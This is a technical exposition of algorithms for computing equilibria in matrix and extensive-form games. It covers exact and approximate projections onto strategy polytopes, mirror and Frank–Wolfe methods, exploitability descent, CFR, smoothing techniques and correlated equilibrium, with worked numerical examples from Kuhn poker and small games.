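In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is paper, which gives the subgradient (1, 0, −1). A step of size 0.5 leads to w = (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8). The sorted entries are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1, and the three tests give 1, 0.25 and −0.1, so j = 2 and λ₂ = −0.05. The projection is (0, 0.25, 0.75).

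All entries that end up positive shift by the same amount, because if one had risen more than another, moving a little probability from the first to the second would bring the point closer to w. The entries that end at zero are always the smallest ones, so they can be found by sorting. Sorting dominates the running time, which is of order n log n. For a simplex with total mass a, the 1 in step 2 becomes a.

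### Why renormalising does not work

Renormalising, which means setting negative entries to zero and dividing by the sum, gives a valid distribution but not the closest one, and it can make the method fail. Suppose we add 10 to every payoff in the earlier two-by-two game. The best strategy is still p = 0.4, but the subgradients become (12, 9) for L and (9, 11) for R. With a step size of 0.01, renormalising takes p from 0.4 to 0.354 if the reply is L and to 0.388 if it is R. Below 0.4 the reply is always R, and p keeps falling until the player always chooses D, where the worst-case loss is 0.8 above the optimum. The Euclidean projection adds the same amount to both entries, so the extra 10 has no effect.

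In a game tree there is a second problem. Renormalising the jack's entries one information set at a time, from the top down, gives (0.625, 0.375, 0.469, 0.156), at distance 0.366 from w. Using the simplex algorithm at each information set instead gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.35, 0.25), at distance 0.316. The true projection is (0.52, 0.48, 0.31, 0.21), at distance 0.290. Both shortcuts choose x₀ without regard to what follows, but a higher x₀ also forces x₆ and x₇ up, and w has too little mass there already. (Exploitability descent, which the next section covers, does project each information set separately, but it works with behavioural probabilities, which no equations link across information sets.)

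### The exact projection onto the sequence-form polytope

The remedy is to first work out how the squared distance further down depends on the mass sent there. Suppose a total mass t reaches the jack's second decision. If t is at least 0.1, the closest way to divide it adds (t − 0.2)/2 to both 0.15 and 0.05. Half the squared distance is then (t − 0.2)²/4, which changes at a rate of (t − 0.2)/2 as more mass is sent down the branch.

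At the first decision, raising x₀ costs x₀ − 0.5 directly and (x₀ − 0.2)/2 below, while raising x₁ costs x₁ − 0.3. The best division makes the two marginal costs equal:

(x₀ − 0.5) + (x₀ − 0.2)/2 = x₁ − 0.3, with x₀ + x₁ = 1.

The solution is x₀ = 0.52, and dividing this mass at the second decision gives x₆ = 0.31 and x₇ = 0.21.

The same calculation works on any tree, because every sequence-form polytope is a treeplex. *Block-Coordinate Methods and Restarting for Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2023) defines a treeplex as a set built from simplexes by two operations: branching, where a player's action leads to further decisions, and taking products, where several information sets can follow the same action. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games* (2022) proves that the marginal cost is an increasing, piecewise linear function with at most as many breakpoints as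 there are sequences. A bottom-up pass combines these functions, adding them at each product. At each branching, it finds how much mass each action would take as a function of marginal cost, adds these functions, and inverts the sum. A top-down pass then starts with mass 1 and computes the projection.

In *Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes*, Chakrabarti, Grand-Clément and Kroer (2024) credit the first such algorithm to Gilpin and colleagues in 2012 and show that its total running time is of order dn log(l + m), where d is the depth of the player's decision tree, n the number of sequences, l the number of sequences with no further decision after them, and m the number of information sets.

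They also consider projecting onto a larger set, the cone of all non-negative multiples of strategies, which takes the same amount of computation. Their method keeps a vector R in this cone and divides it by its total mass to get a strategy. Starting from R = 0, doubling the step size doubles every R and leaves every strategy unchanged, so there is no step size to tune. The average strategies still converge at a rate of 1/√T. In their tests, this method was the best of several projection-based variants, though a version of CFR was much faster in some games. They suspect that CFR benefits from handling each information set at its own scale, since entries deep in the tree are often far smaller than entries near the root.

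### The linear algebra without x ≥ 0

The inequalities are what make the exact projection complicated. If we drop x ≥ 0 and keep only Fx = f₀, the closest point to w has a formula. At that point the displacement x − w must be perpendicular to every direction that preserves the equations, so it has the form Fᵀν for some vector ν with one entry per information set. Substituting x = w + Fᵀν into Fx = f₀ gives FFᵀν = f₀ − Fw, and hence

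x = w + Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹(f₀ − Fw).

The work lies in solving the linear system with the matrix FFᵀ. Farina and colleagues used this formula in their work on correlation and showed that the system is easy. Two information sets have a non-zero entry in FFᵀ only if they are closely related:

- −1 if one is the parent of the other, meaning that an action at the first leads to the second with no decision by the same player in between;
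- 1 if they are siblings, meaning that both follow the same sequence.

On the diagonal stands the number of actions, plus 1 if the player has moved before.

For the jack, FFᵀ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 3), and f₀ − Fw = (0.2, 0.3). Eliminating the second decision changes the first equation to (2 − 1/3)ν₁ = 0.2 + 0.3/3, so ν₁ = 0.18 and ν₂ = (0.3 + 0.18)/3 = 0.16. The four entries of w increase by 0.02, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.16, which gives (0.52, 0.48, 0.31, 0.21) again. The formula agrees with the exact projection here because no entry is negative.

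Elimination usually creates new non-zero entries, because removing one unknown links all the unknowns that shared an equation with it. Working from the bottom of the tree upwards avoids this. When the program removes an information set, its only remaining neighbours are its parent and any siblings, which already have non-zero entries with one another. The Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = FFᵀ, is therefore as sparse as FFᵀ. Since F does not change during the run, the program computes L once, and each projection then needs only two triangular solves.

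Farina and colleagues bound the work of removing one information set by the square of the number of actions. But the set's neighbours are its siblings, so the bound should depend on the number of siblings instead. If 1,000 observations can follow one action, the corresponding block of L has about half a million entries.

The formula can fail when the step is longer. A step of size 3 from the random strategy gives w = (0.5, −1.5, −0.75, −1.75), for which the formula returns (0.7, 0.3, 0.85, −0.15). The last entry, for calling, is negative, and setting it to zero violates the equation x₆ + x₇ = x₀. The correct projection is (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0).

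### Splitting the polytope into easy sets

The strategy polytope is the intersection of two sets that are each easy to project onto, the solutions of Fx = f₀ and the vectors with no negative entries. The exact algorithm makes this split unnecessary for one player's strategies, but Farina and colleagues needed a similar one for a mediator's plans, because they knew of no efficient way to project onto the set of plans. In a two-player game without chance moves, such a plan is a table with rows for one player's sequences and columns for the other's, and every row and column must satisfy the sequence-form equations. They treated the polytope of plans as the intersection of three sets, defined by the row equations, the column equations and the requirement that no entry be negative. The rows don't share entries, so a program can project all of them in parallel, and likewise the columns.

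Projecting onto the sets in turn leads to a point in their intersection, but not always to the closest one. Suppose we want the point (a, b) closest to (1, 0.5) that satisfies b ≤ 0 and a + b ≤ 0. Projecting onto the first set gives (1, 0), and projecting that onto the second gives (0.5, −0.5). The procedure stops there because this point satisfies both conditions, but (0.25, −0.25) also satisfies them and is closer to (1, 0.5).

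Dykstra's algorithm, which Richard Dykstra published in 1983, corrects this. It stores the displacement from the last projection onto each set and adds it back before projecting onto that set again.

1. In the first round, the projection onto the first set removes (0, 0.5), and the projection onto the second removes (0.5, 0.5).
2. In the second round, the algorithm adds (0, 0.5) back to (0.5, −0.5), which gives (0.5, 0). This already lies in the first set.
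3. It then adds (0.5, 0.5), which gives (1, 0.5), and projects onto the second set to reach (0.25, −0.25).

Two rounds are enough here, but in general the algorithm only approaches the projection in the limit, and a subgradient method would have to rerun it at every step. Farina and colleagues rejected the algorithm because of this "dramatic overhead".

They turned instead to a scheme from Wang and Bertsekas (2013), in *Incremental Constraint Projection-Proximal Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization*, which takes a subgradient step, projects onto only one of the sets, and moves on to the next set at the next step:

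x ← Πᵢ(x − αₖg), where i is the set chosen at step k.

The iterates may now lie outside the polytope. We can still compute a subgradient there, because the best-response pass can maximise xᵀAy over y for any vector x. However, the convergence proof from the previous section no longer holds, because it requires f(x) − f* to be nonnegative, and f can be lower than f* outside the polytope. Wang and Bertsekas therefore track the distance to the polytope as well as the distance to a minimiser. Each projection tends to reduce the distance to the polytope by a constant factor, while the subgradient steps that increase it keep getting shorter, so the iterates approach the polytope faster than they approach the optimum.

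When the method projects fully onto each chosen set, the proof requires step sizes whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. Steps of c/k meet this condition, but the c/√k steps of the previous section do not. Under these conditions, the iterates converge to a minimiser with probability 1, whether the method picks the sets at random or in a fixed cycle.

The speed of convergence is less settled. *Stochastic First-Order Methods with Random Constraint Projection* (Wang and Bertsekas, 2016) proves rates for its general framework under suitable step sizes. After k steps, the error in the objective is of order 1/√k, the same as with full projections, and the constraint violation is of order (log k)/k. It is not clear that this result covers the fixed cycle used by Farina and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that no bound was known. For a related class of problems called variational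 inequalities, Wang and Bertsekas found that random order converges substantially faster than cyclic order, so a fixed cycle may not be the best choice.

### Mirror steps and dilated entropy

A different way to avoid the projection is to change the meaning of "closest". The projected step can also be written as a minimisation over the strategy polytope,

x ← the z in X that minimises α g·z + ½‖z − x‖².

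A mirror step replaces the squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a measure of difference that suits the polytope better. On a simplex, the usual choice is the sum of zᵢ ln(zᵢ/xᵢ), which comes from entropy. The minimiser then has a closed form, obtained by multiplying each xᵢ by e^(−αgᵢ) and dividing by the total. In the rock-paper-scissors example, this step gives (0.23, 0.29, 0.48), whereas the projection gave (0, 0.25, 0.75). Renormalising is harmless here because adding a constant to every gᵢ multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

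For game trees, Hoda, Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm introduced dilated regularisers in 2010. These apply a simplex measure to the behavioural probabilities at each information set and weight the result by the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead there. With entropy, the whole step becomes a recursion on the tree. If b[I, a] is the current probability of action a at information set I, the bottom-up pass computes

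cost[I, a] = g[I, a] + the sum of V(I′) over the information sets I′ that can come next,

V(I) = −(1/α) ln(the sum over a of b[I, a] · e^(−α cost[I, a])).

The new probability of a is proportional to b[I, a] · e^(−α cost[I, a]). This is the best-response pass with a soft minimum instead of a hard one. As α grows, V(I) approaches the lowest cost and the new strategy approaches a best response.

For the jack, with α = 0.3, the second decision has a soft cost of 0.496. The player therefore compares 0.496 for checking with 0.667 for betting, and the new entries are (0.513, 0.487, 0.269, 0.244). These entries satisfy the sequence-form equations because the program multiplies the new probabilities down the tree.

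One mirror step takes time proportional to the number of sequences. According to *Block-Coordinate Methods and Restarting for Solving Extensive-Form Games*, dilated regularisers are the only known way to achieve this. The error still shrinks like 1/√T, but the constant can be much smaller. In a matrix game with 1,000 actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, a subgradient may have length √1000, so the Euclidean guarantee from a uniform start is about 32/√T. The guarantee for the entropy step is √(2 ln 1000)/√T, or about 3.7/√T, so it needs roughly 70 times fewer iterations to guarantee the same accuracy.

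### Methods that need only best responses

Some methods never measure distance at all. Minimising g·s over the player's polytope is a best-response calculation, this time for the player who chooses x, and the Frank–Wolfe algorithm uses the answer s directly:

x ← t/(t + 2) · x + 2/(t + 2) · s, for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The new point is an average of two strategies, so it stays in the polytope. However, as Chakrabarti, Farina and Kroer (2023), in *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles*, note, the usual guarantees assume a smooth function, and f has kinks. A small game shows what can go wrong. These are the opponent's payoffs:

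| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Move 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Move 3 | −½ | −½ |

The player should always choose move 3, which limits the opponent to −½. But move 1 is best against L, and move 2 is best against R. If each subgradient comes from a single pure reply, Frank–Wolfe never adds move 3 to the mixture, and f never falls below 0.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, avoids this trap by playing the best response to the average of the opponent's past replies. When L makes up between a quarter and three quarters of those replies, the best response is move 3. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average strategies converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games. But Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, convergence becomes much slower as the number of actions grows. A later method, follow the perturbed leader, adds random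 noise to the accumulated payoffs before each best response and converges at a rate of 1/√T.

An algorithm can also use best responses to compute the projection itself. The squared distance to w is smooth and strongly convex, so away-step Frank–Wolfe, a variant that can also remove weight from earlier best responses, converges linearly on any polytope. The rate depends on a geometric constant called the facial distance. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that this constant is at least 1/√n for a sequence-form polytope with n sequences, so convergence doesn't slow drastically in large games. Their method needs about log t best responses to approximate the projection at iteration t.

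When both players run the method and use their last payoffs to predict the next ones, the error after a total of N best responses is of order (log N)/N. The best earlier rate for methods of this kind was 1/√N. Without predictions, the guarantee is slightly worse than 1/√N, but this version beat the existing projection-free methods in experiments.

### Cost per step and guarantees

The table leaves out the cost of computing g, which every method has to pay.

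| Method | Extra work per step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact projection | order dn log(l + m) | DG/√T |
| Dykstra's algorithm | many rounds of easy projections | approaches that of exact projection as the rounds increase |
| One set per step | one easy projection | convergence; order 1/√k under further conditions |
| Mirror step with dilated entropy | order n | order 1/√T, often with a better constant |
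| Fictitious play | one best response | convergence, possibly very slow |
| Perturbed leader | one best response | order 1/√T |
| Away-step Frank–Wolfe | about log t best responses | order √(log N/N), or (log N)/N with predictions |

The extra work of projecting exactly onto one player's strategies matters most when the game tree has few states per information set. The version of liar's dice used in the best-response timings has only about 15, so the factor d log(l + m) could make an exact projection slower than the best response, while a mirror step would still be fast. Phantom tic-tac-toe has more than 3,000 states per information set, so computing g takes up far more of the time. For a mediator's plans, projection was the main bottleneck in the largest games that Farina and colleagues tried, even though each step projected onto only one set.

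## Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, a strategy that minimises f is one player's half of a Nash equilibrium. The subgradient loop improves only x, while the opponent plays a pure best response at each iteration. Each of these responses may be a poor strategy on its own, but their average approximates the opponent's half of the equilibrium.

### The average of the best replies

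The distance inequality behind the convergence proof holds for every strategy z in X, not only for a minimiser. Adding it up over T iterations gives

average of g_t·(x_t − z) ≤ D²/(2αT) + αG²/2,

where D is now the distance from the starting point to the farthest strategy in X. The left-hand side is the player's average regret, the amount per iteration that the player would have gained by using z throughout against the same replies.

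Since g_t = Ay_t and y_t is a best response to x_t, the product g_t·x_t equals f(x_t). The average of g_t·z is zᵀAȳ, where ȳ is the average of the replies. The average strategy x̄ has a value no higher than the average of the values f(x_t), because f is convex. Writing ε for the right-hand side and choosing the z that does best against ȳ, we get

f(x̄) − min over z in X of zᵀAȳ ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the duality gap of (x̄, ȳ), the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, so neither can gain more than ε. Waugh and Bagnell prove more generally that if two players each have average regret below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. Here the opponent always replies optimally and so has no positive regret, which improves the bound from 2ε to ε.

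In the two-by-two game, the replies over one cycle were L, R, L, R, R. L's share is 0.4, as in the opponent's equilibrium strategy, and the average of p is also 0.4, so the duality gap is zero. The shares match the opponent's equilibrium strategy exactly because p ends the cycle where it began. Two steps of −0.15 cancel three of +0.1, which is only possible if the average reply makes the player indifferent between U and D.

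If the run stops after four replies, L's share is 0.5, and the player could limit the loss to 0 by always choosing D. The average of p is still 0.4, so the gap is 0.2. The gap falls to 0.089 after nine replies and 0.057 after fourteen.

The player can compute this gap without knowing the value of the game. One best-response pass evaluates f(x̄), and another finds the player's best reply to ȳ. The resulting values bracket f*, so their difference can serve as a stopping test, which a single subgradient could not provide.

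Approximating both players' equilibrium strategies takes more iterations than approximating one player's, because D is larger. In Kuhn poker, player 1's farthest strategy from uniform play is to always check and then fold, at a distance of √3.375 ≈ 1.84. Guaranteeing a duality gap of 0.01 takes about 71,000 iterations, compared with 26,400 for player 1's strategy alone.

In a game tree, both averages are taken over sequence-form vectors. Rudolph and colleagues explain that playing such an average is equivalent to drawing one of the iterates at random before the game and following it to the end.

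### Exploitability descent

Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, apply the same idea to behavioural strategies. Both players minimise their own worst-case loss at the same time, and each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute a best response to each player's current strategy.
2. At each information set, compute what every action would earn against the opponent's best response if the player followed the current strategy afterwards.
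3. Add α times these values to the action probabilities and project the result back onto the simplex.

The projections are simple because each involves only one information set. The players will use the strategies being optimised, so there is no average to maintain. This is useful when a neural network represents the strategy. Jie Tang, Keiran Paster and Pieter Abbeel had independently presented a similar algorithm in 2018.

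The drawback is that f need not be convex in behavioural probabilities. Lockhart and colleagues show that the gradient against a best response is a generalised gradient of the worst-case payoff, but following that gradient alone leads only to a local optimum. Their guarantee for games with hidden information comes from counterfactual regret minimisation.

CFR computes a counterfactual value for each action at an information set. For every position in the set, it multiplies the expected payoff after the action by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to that position, and adds the results. It leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the position. The regret for an action is its counterfactual value minus the value of the current mixture, summed over the iterations. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets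 at the information sets. The player can therefore run any low-regret method for a simplex at each information set. The usual choice is regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its positive accumulated regret.

In ordinary CFR, each player updates against the other's current strategy. In CFR-BR, introduced by Johanson and colleagues in 2012, each player updates against a best response instead. Waugh and Bagnell describe CFR-BR as CFR applied to the minimisation of f. Exploitability descent with counterfactual values is the version of CFR-BR that uses a projected gradient step at each information set.

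The regret bound then guarantees the quality of the best iterate without requiring convexity. Because the opponent always replies optimally, the player's loss at iteration t is f(x_t). If the total regret is at most R, the average of these losses is within R/T of f*, and the best iterate is at least as good as the average. Lockhart and colleagues point out that the same argument strengthens the original result for CFR-BR, which guaranteed a good current strategy only with high probability.

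With steps of 1/√t, their bound on the best iterate's error is

2|S|(√T + (√T − ½)|A|Δ²)/T,

where |S| is the number of the player's information sets, |A| the number of actions and Δ the range of payoffs. For Kuhn poker this is about 396/√T, so an error of 0.01 would take 1.6 billion iterations. The sequence-form guarantee is far better because it uses the actual lengths of the subgradients, whereas this bound allows for the full range of payoffs at every information set.

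### Ordinary and counterfactual values

The guarantee depends on how the algorithm weights the action values. An action value, or q-value, is the expected payoff of an action given that play has reached the information set. Multiplying it by the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to get there gives the counterfactual value. Multiplying that by the player's own probability of getting there gives the true gradient for behavioural probabilities.

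Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker checks half the time and then faces a bet. The table gives player 1's payoffs for folding and for calling.

| Player 1's card and player 2's reply | Ordinary values | Counterfactual values | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack; player 2 bets after every check | −1, −2 | −1/3, −2/3 | −1/6, −1/3 |
| Jack; player 2 bets only with the king | −1, −2 | −1/6, −1/3 | −1/12, −1/6 |
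| King; player 2 bets only with the king | undefined | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, player 1 holds the only king and never faces a bet. The ordinary value is 0 divided by 0.

Even when the ordinary values are defined, they can give the wrong weight to different iterations. Suppose that, at some information set, action a earns 1 more than b on odd iterations and 1 less on even ones. These differences cancel, so the probabilities stay near an even split. But if the opponent lets play reach the information set with probability 1 on odd iterations and 0.1 on even ones, always choosing a would gain an average of 0.225 per iteration over the even split, and this average regret would not shrink. Counterfactual values include these probabilities as weights, so the local method would put more probability on a.

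Ordinary values add a term of order T to the bound on total regret. Dividing by T leaves a constant, so the bound on average regret does not approach zero. Lockhart and colleagues originally claimed convergence with ordinary values, but withdrew the claim after a correction to an earlier theorem it relied on. The correction did not affect the result for counterfactual values.

### Experiments with exploitability descent

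Lockhart and colleagues also saw progress stall in some experiments with ordinary values, so they reported results only for counterfactual ones. However, they replaced the projection with a softmax. Each action a has a score θ_a, its probability π(a) is proportional to e^θ_a, and the update is

θ_a ← θ_a + απ(a)(value of a − average value).

The factor π(a) slows the recovery of an action whose probability has become small. At a probability of 0.01, its score moves a fiftieth as fast as it would at 0.5 for the same advantage. Lockhart and colleagues have no finite-time bound for this version, so their theorem does not directly explain the experimental results.

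They used four games:

- Kuhn poker.
- Leduc hold'em.
- Liar's dice with one six-sided die per player.
- Goofspiel with four cards per player. The players bid for point cards and learn who won each bid, but not what the other player bid.

When it used a table with a separate entry for each information set, exploitability descent converged at about the same rate per iteration as CFR and fictitious play. With neural networks, its progress was more erratic, but in two of the games the network reached a lower duality gap than any of the tabular methods in the same number of iterations. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that the network generalised across similar situations. They plotted the best result for each game from a sweep over network sizes, regularisation and learning rates, which favours the networks somewhat.

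In Leduc hold'em, the neural version of exploitability descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 after 100,000 iterations. Neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method that learns approximate best responses from sampled games, needed about a million. Lockhart and colleagues warn that the two methods are not directly comparable, because exploitability descent computed an exact best response and evaluated every information set at each iteration. However, it did not need the two million stored examples that the older method used. They define exploitability as one player's possible gain, but their plots show the sum of both players' gains.

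These results date from 2019 and concern games small enough that exact best responses take little computation. In 2026, Rudolph and colleagues compared learning methods on the five much larger games for which they had built exact best-response software. They suspected that researchers had underestimated ordinary policy-gradient methods, which have a network play against itself and make the actions that earned higher payoffs more probable.

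Simple self-play can go round in circles, as when each player keeps chasing the other in rock-paper-scissors. Magnetic mirror descent, one of the methods in the comparison, counters this by maximising

expected payoff − a·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, π_t).

KL is the entropy-based divergence used in the mirror step. The first penalty pulls the new strategy π towards a fixed reference strategy ρ, and the second keeps it close to the current strategy π_t. PPO and PPG, two general-purpose policy-gradient methods, similarly reward randomness and limit the size of each change to the strategy.

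Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings of each of seven algorithms on each game, with three runs per setting. They then repeated the best five settings ten times each, totaling 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 processor-hours. The three general policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. None of the methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR outperformed them, either in exploitability (here averaged over the two seats) or in direct matches. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the three beat neural fictitious self-play by 0.28 to 0.30 points per game.

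This is strong evidence against dismissing policy gradients but less informative about subgradient descent. Exploitability descent was not among the seven algorithms, and the policy gradient methods trained against current opponents rather than best responses. Rudolph and colleagues also note that four of their games resemble one another and that they tested only one method from each older family. They add that all runs stopped after 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested every algorithm was still improving.

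### Smoothing out the kinks

The worst-case bound for subgradient methods is of order 1/ε² iterations because the best reply can change abruptly. Smoothing methods use the form of f to avoid this. They replace it with

f_μ(x) = max over y in Y of (xᵀAy − μd(y)),

where d is a regulariser such as dilated entropy, shifted so that its smallest value is zero. The penalty favours mixed replies, so the best reply now changes gradually as x changes. If d never exceeds Ω, then f_μ is at most μΩ below f.

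For the two-by-two game with μ = 0.1 and ordinary entropy, the smoothed reply gives L and R weights proportional to e^(10(3p − 1)) and e^(10(1 − 2p)). The slope of f_μ is zero when these weights are 0.4 and 0.6, which happens at p ≈ 0.392. At this p, the smoothed reply is exactly the opponent's equilibrium strategy, and the true f is 0.216, compared with its minimum of 0.2.

A smaller μ brings the minimum closer to the true one but makes the gradient change faster, at a rate proportional to 1/μ. After T iterations on a smooth function, accelerated gradient methods have an error proportional to this rate divided by T². The total error is therefore of order μ + 1/(μT²), which is of order 1/T when μ is proportional to 1/T. Reaching an accuracy of ε then takes order 1/ε iterations.

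Nesterov's excessive gap technique avoids having to fix μ in advance. It smooths both players' problems, using f_μ for x and, for y,

φ_ν(y) = min over x in X of (xᵀAy + νd(x)).

Without smoothing, φ(y) never exceeds f(x). Smoothing raises φ and lowers f, so with large enough μ and ν the algorithm can start with φ_ν(y) ≥ f_μ(x). It then alternately reduces μ and ν, adjusting the strategies to preserve the inequality. Since f(x) ≤ f_μ(x) + μΩ_Y and φ(y) ≥ φ_ν(y) − νΩ_X, the duality gap f(x) − φ(y) is at most μΩ_Y + νΩ_X. This bound shrinks like 1/T because both parameters do.

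In a matrix game with 1,000 actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the guaranteed gap with entropy is about 27.6/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes about 2,800 iterations. The corresponding subgradient method with entropy takes about 138,000.

For game trees, the constant in the guarantee depends on how the regulariser weights the information sets. *Faster algorithms for extensive-form game solving via improved smoothing functions* (Kroer, Waugh and colleagues, 2018) gives weights that improve the guarantee by a factor of order bᵈd, where b is the average number of branches and d is the depth of the tree. For b = 3 and d = 4, bᵈd is 324.

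### Proved rates and measured speed

The table gives the proved number of iterations, or of best responses where stated, needed to bring the duality gap below ε. It omits constants that depend on the size of the game.

| Method | Proved rate |
|---|---|
| Projected subgradient, averaged | 1/ε² |
| CFR and CFR+, averaged | 1/ε² |
| Excessive gap technique | 1/ε |
| Repeated smoothing | ln(1/ε), times a condition number of the game |
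| Away-step Frank–Wolfe with predictions, averaged | (1/ε) log(1/ε) best responses |
| Double oracle | no general rate |

The condition number for Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm's repeated smoothing method is hard to estimate and may be enormous. The same is true of the constant in the linear-growth bound for subgradient methods. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove a similar linear rate for the last iterate of their best-response method, up to the error from its approximate projections. They also prove a bound that has no game-dependent constant, but it shows only that the method's best iterate has an error of order 1/√T.

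Double oracle repeatedly solves a small game made up of the best responses found so far, then adds new best responses to it. It eventually finds an equilibrium of a finite game, but Rudolph and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and Sandholm of exponential lower bounds on the number of iterations.

Actual running times do not follow the order of the table. CFR+ has no better proven convergence rate than CFR, but it is usually much faster. It resets negative accumulated regrets to zero, so it can play an action again soon after that action becomes useful. It also gives later iterations more weight in the average.

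Kroer and colleagues compared CFR+ with the excessive gap technique on two endgames from Libratus, a program that beat professional players at no-limit hold'em. The larger endgame had 176 million leaves and more than 140,000 sequences for each player. CFR+ and a version of the excessive gap technique with more aggressive steps both reached the target duality gap of one thousandth of a big blind in about 400 iterations. In the smaller endgame, standard CFR and a more cautious version of the excessive gap technique took about 3,000 iterations to reach the same gap.

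Comparing iteration counts favours the excessive gap technique, because its steps take more computation than those of CFR+. CFR+ needed about 800 multiplications by the payoff matrix to reach the target, while the aggressive version of the excessive gap technique needed about 1,800. But CFR+ began to slow near the end of one run, and the excessive gap technique's 1/T guarantee may make it a better choice when high precision is needed.

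Kroer, Waugh and colleagues had found a similar pattern on enlarged versions of Leduc hold'em and a security game. Their tuned excessive gap technique was substantially faster than CFR, even when CFR reset negative regrets. CFR+ was faster still, and they attribute its remaining advantage entirely to its aggressive step sizes.

Waugh and Bagnell propose that CFR does better than its bound because both players change their strategies gradually and so effectively smooth each other's problems. In CFR-BR, the opponent is a best responder that can switch abruptly from one pure strategy to another, and progress is more erratic and closer to the worst-case rate. This suggests that controlling f directly with a subgradient method slows convergence, in addition to requiring an exact best response.

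### Steepest descent on the duality gap

A different way to deal with the kinks is to consider several near-best replies at once. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games*, do this for matrix games with payoffs between 0 and 1. They adapt a procedure that others had used as the first phase of algorithms for general-sum games. The function they minimise is

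V(x, y) = f(x) − min over z in X of zᵀAy.

V is convex in x and y together, and it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. Each iteration has three steps:

1. List the opponent's pure replies to x that are within ρ of the best, and the player's pure moves that are within ρ of the best against y.
2. Find target strategies x′ and y′ that minimise γ, the highest payoff of any listed reply against x′ minus the lowest payoff of y′ against any listed move. This is a linear program.
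3. Move both strategies a fraction ρ/2 of the way to their targets.

The new strategies are averages of old ones, so the method needs no projection.

In the earlier three-move game, replies L and R tied at the uniform strategy, and a step against the subgradient from either reply alone raised f. When the list includes both replies, the linear program's solution is x′ = (1/3, 2/3, 0), against which both replies earn −1/3. Every step towards x′ lowers f, and in this game x′ is also the exact minimiser.

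The margin ρ matters because exact ties are rare away from equilibrium. With only one reply on the list, the linear program would choose a best response to it, and the method would become a simple exchange of best responses. The margin also justifies the step length. An unlisted reply trails the best one by more than ρ, and moving only ρ/2 of the way to x′ is too little for it to overtake. The listed replies and moves therefore determine the new duality gap, and

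new V ≤ (1 − ρ/2)V + (ρ/2)γ.

With an equilibrium pair, every listed reply yields at most the value of the game, and the payoff against every listed move is at least that value. The smallest γ is therefore at most zero, so each step multiplies V by at most 1 − ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, about 90 steps are enough to reduce V from its maximum of 1 to 0.01.

Fasoulakis and colleagues first use a looser bound on the decrease in each step and show that the method reaches a duality gap of δ in order (1/(ρδ)) log(1/δ) iterations. They improve this to order (1/ρ) log(1/δ) by running the method in stages and halving the target gap at each stage. Another variant also reduces ρ along with the target and needs order 1/√δ iterations.

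These counts cannot be compared with counts of subgradient steps, because each iteration solves a linear program. With ρ = 1, the program covers the whole game, and solving it once gives an exact equilibrium. A small ρ allows only short steps and usually keeps the program small, though in the worst case the program may still include nearly every pure strategy. The method also needs direct access to the payoff matrix, whereas a subgradient method needs only the matrix's products with vectors. The analysis does not cover game trees, which have too many pure strategies to list.

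Fasoulakis and colleagues tested their method on random games with 500 to 5,000 pure strategies per player, aiming for a duality gap of 0.01. The fastest version departed from the theory by always listing each player's 100 best replies. It also solved the linear programs only approximately and chose the step length by search.

This version was much faster than a standard linear-programming solver applied to the whole game. Optimistic gradient descent–ascent adjusts both strategies at once and uses the previous gradient to predict the next. The method had a clear advantage over this algorithm when starting from pure strategies. When starting from uniform strategies, it was slower on smaller games and faster on very large ones.

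Starting from uniform strategies gives a small initial duality gap in such games. With 5,000 strategies and independent payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best reply to uniform play earns only about 0.515, so the gap starts near 0.03. The comparison also used a single step size, 0.01, for the optimistic method and did not include CFR+ or the excessive gap technique. When Fasoulakis and colleagues required much higher accuracy than 0.01, their own method occasionally got stuck.

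## Correlated equilibrium with a mediator

The methods in the previous section require one player's gain to be the other's loss. When the players' interests only partly conflict, minimising the opponent's payoff does not usually lead to an equilibrium. The approach works again with a mediator, who chooses a joint plan and privately recommends moves to the players. An imaginary opponent, the deviator, looks for the most profitable way to disobey, and the mediator chooses the plan to minimise what the deviator can gain. This gain is again a maximum of linear functions, so the subgradient loop applies even though the players' game is not zero-sum.

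### Private recommendations

Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each can wait or go. If both wait, they get 6 each. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, they get nothing.

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws an outcome from a publicly known distribution and tells each player only their own action. Here the mediator might tell both drivers to wait with probability 1/2, only the first to go with probability 1/4, and only the second to go with probability 1/4. A driver told to wait knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other was too. Waiting then earns 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, and going earns 2/3 × 7 = 14/3, so disobeying gains nothing. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so disobeying would lower the payoff from 7 to 6. The drivers earn 10.5 in total, compared with about 9.33 in the best Nash equilibrium.

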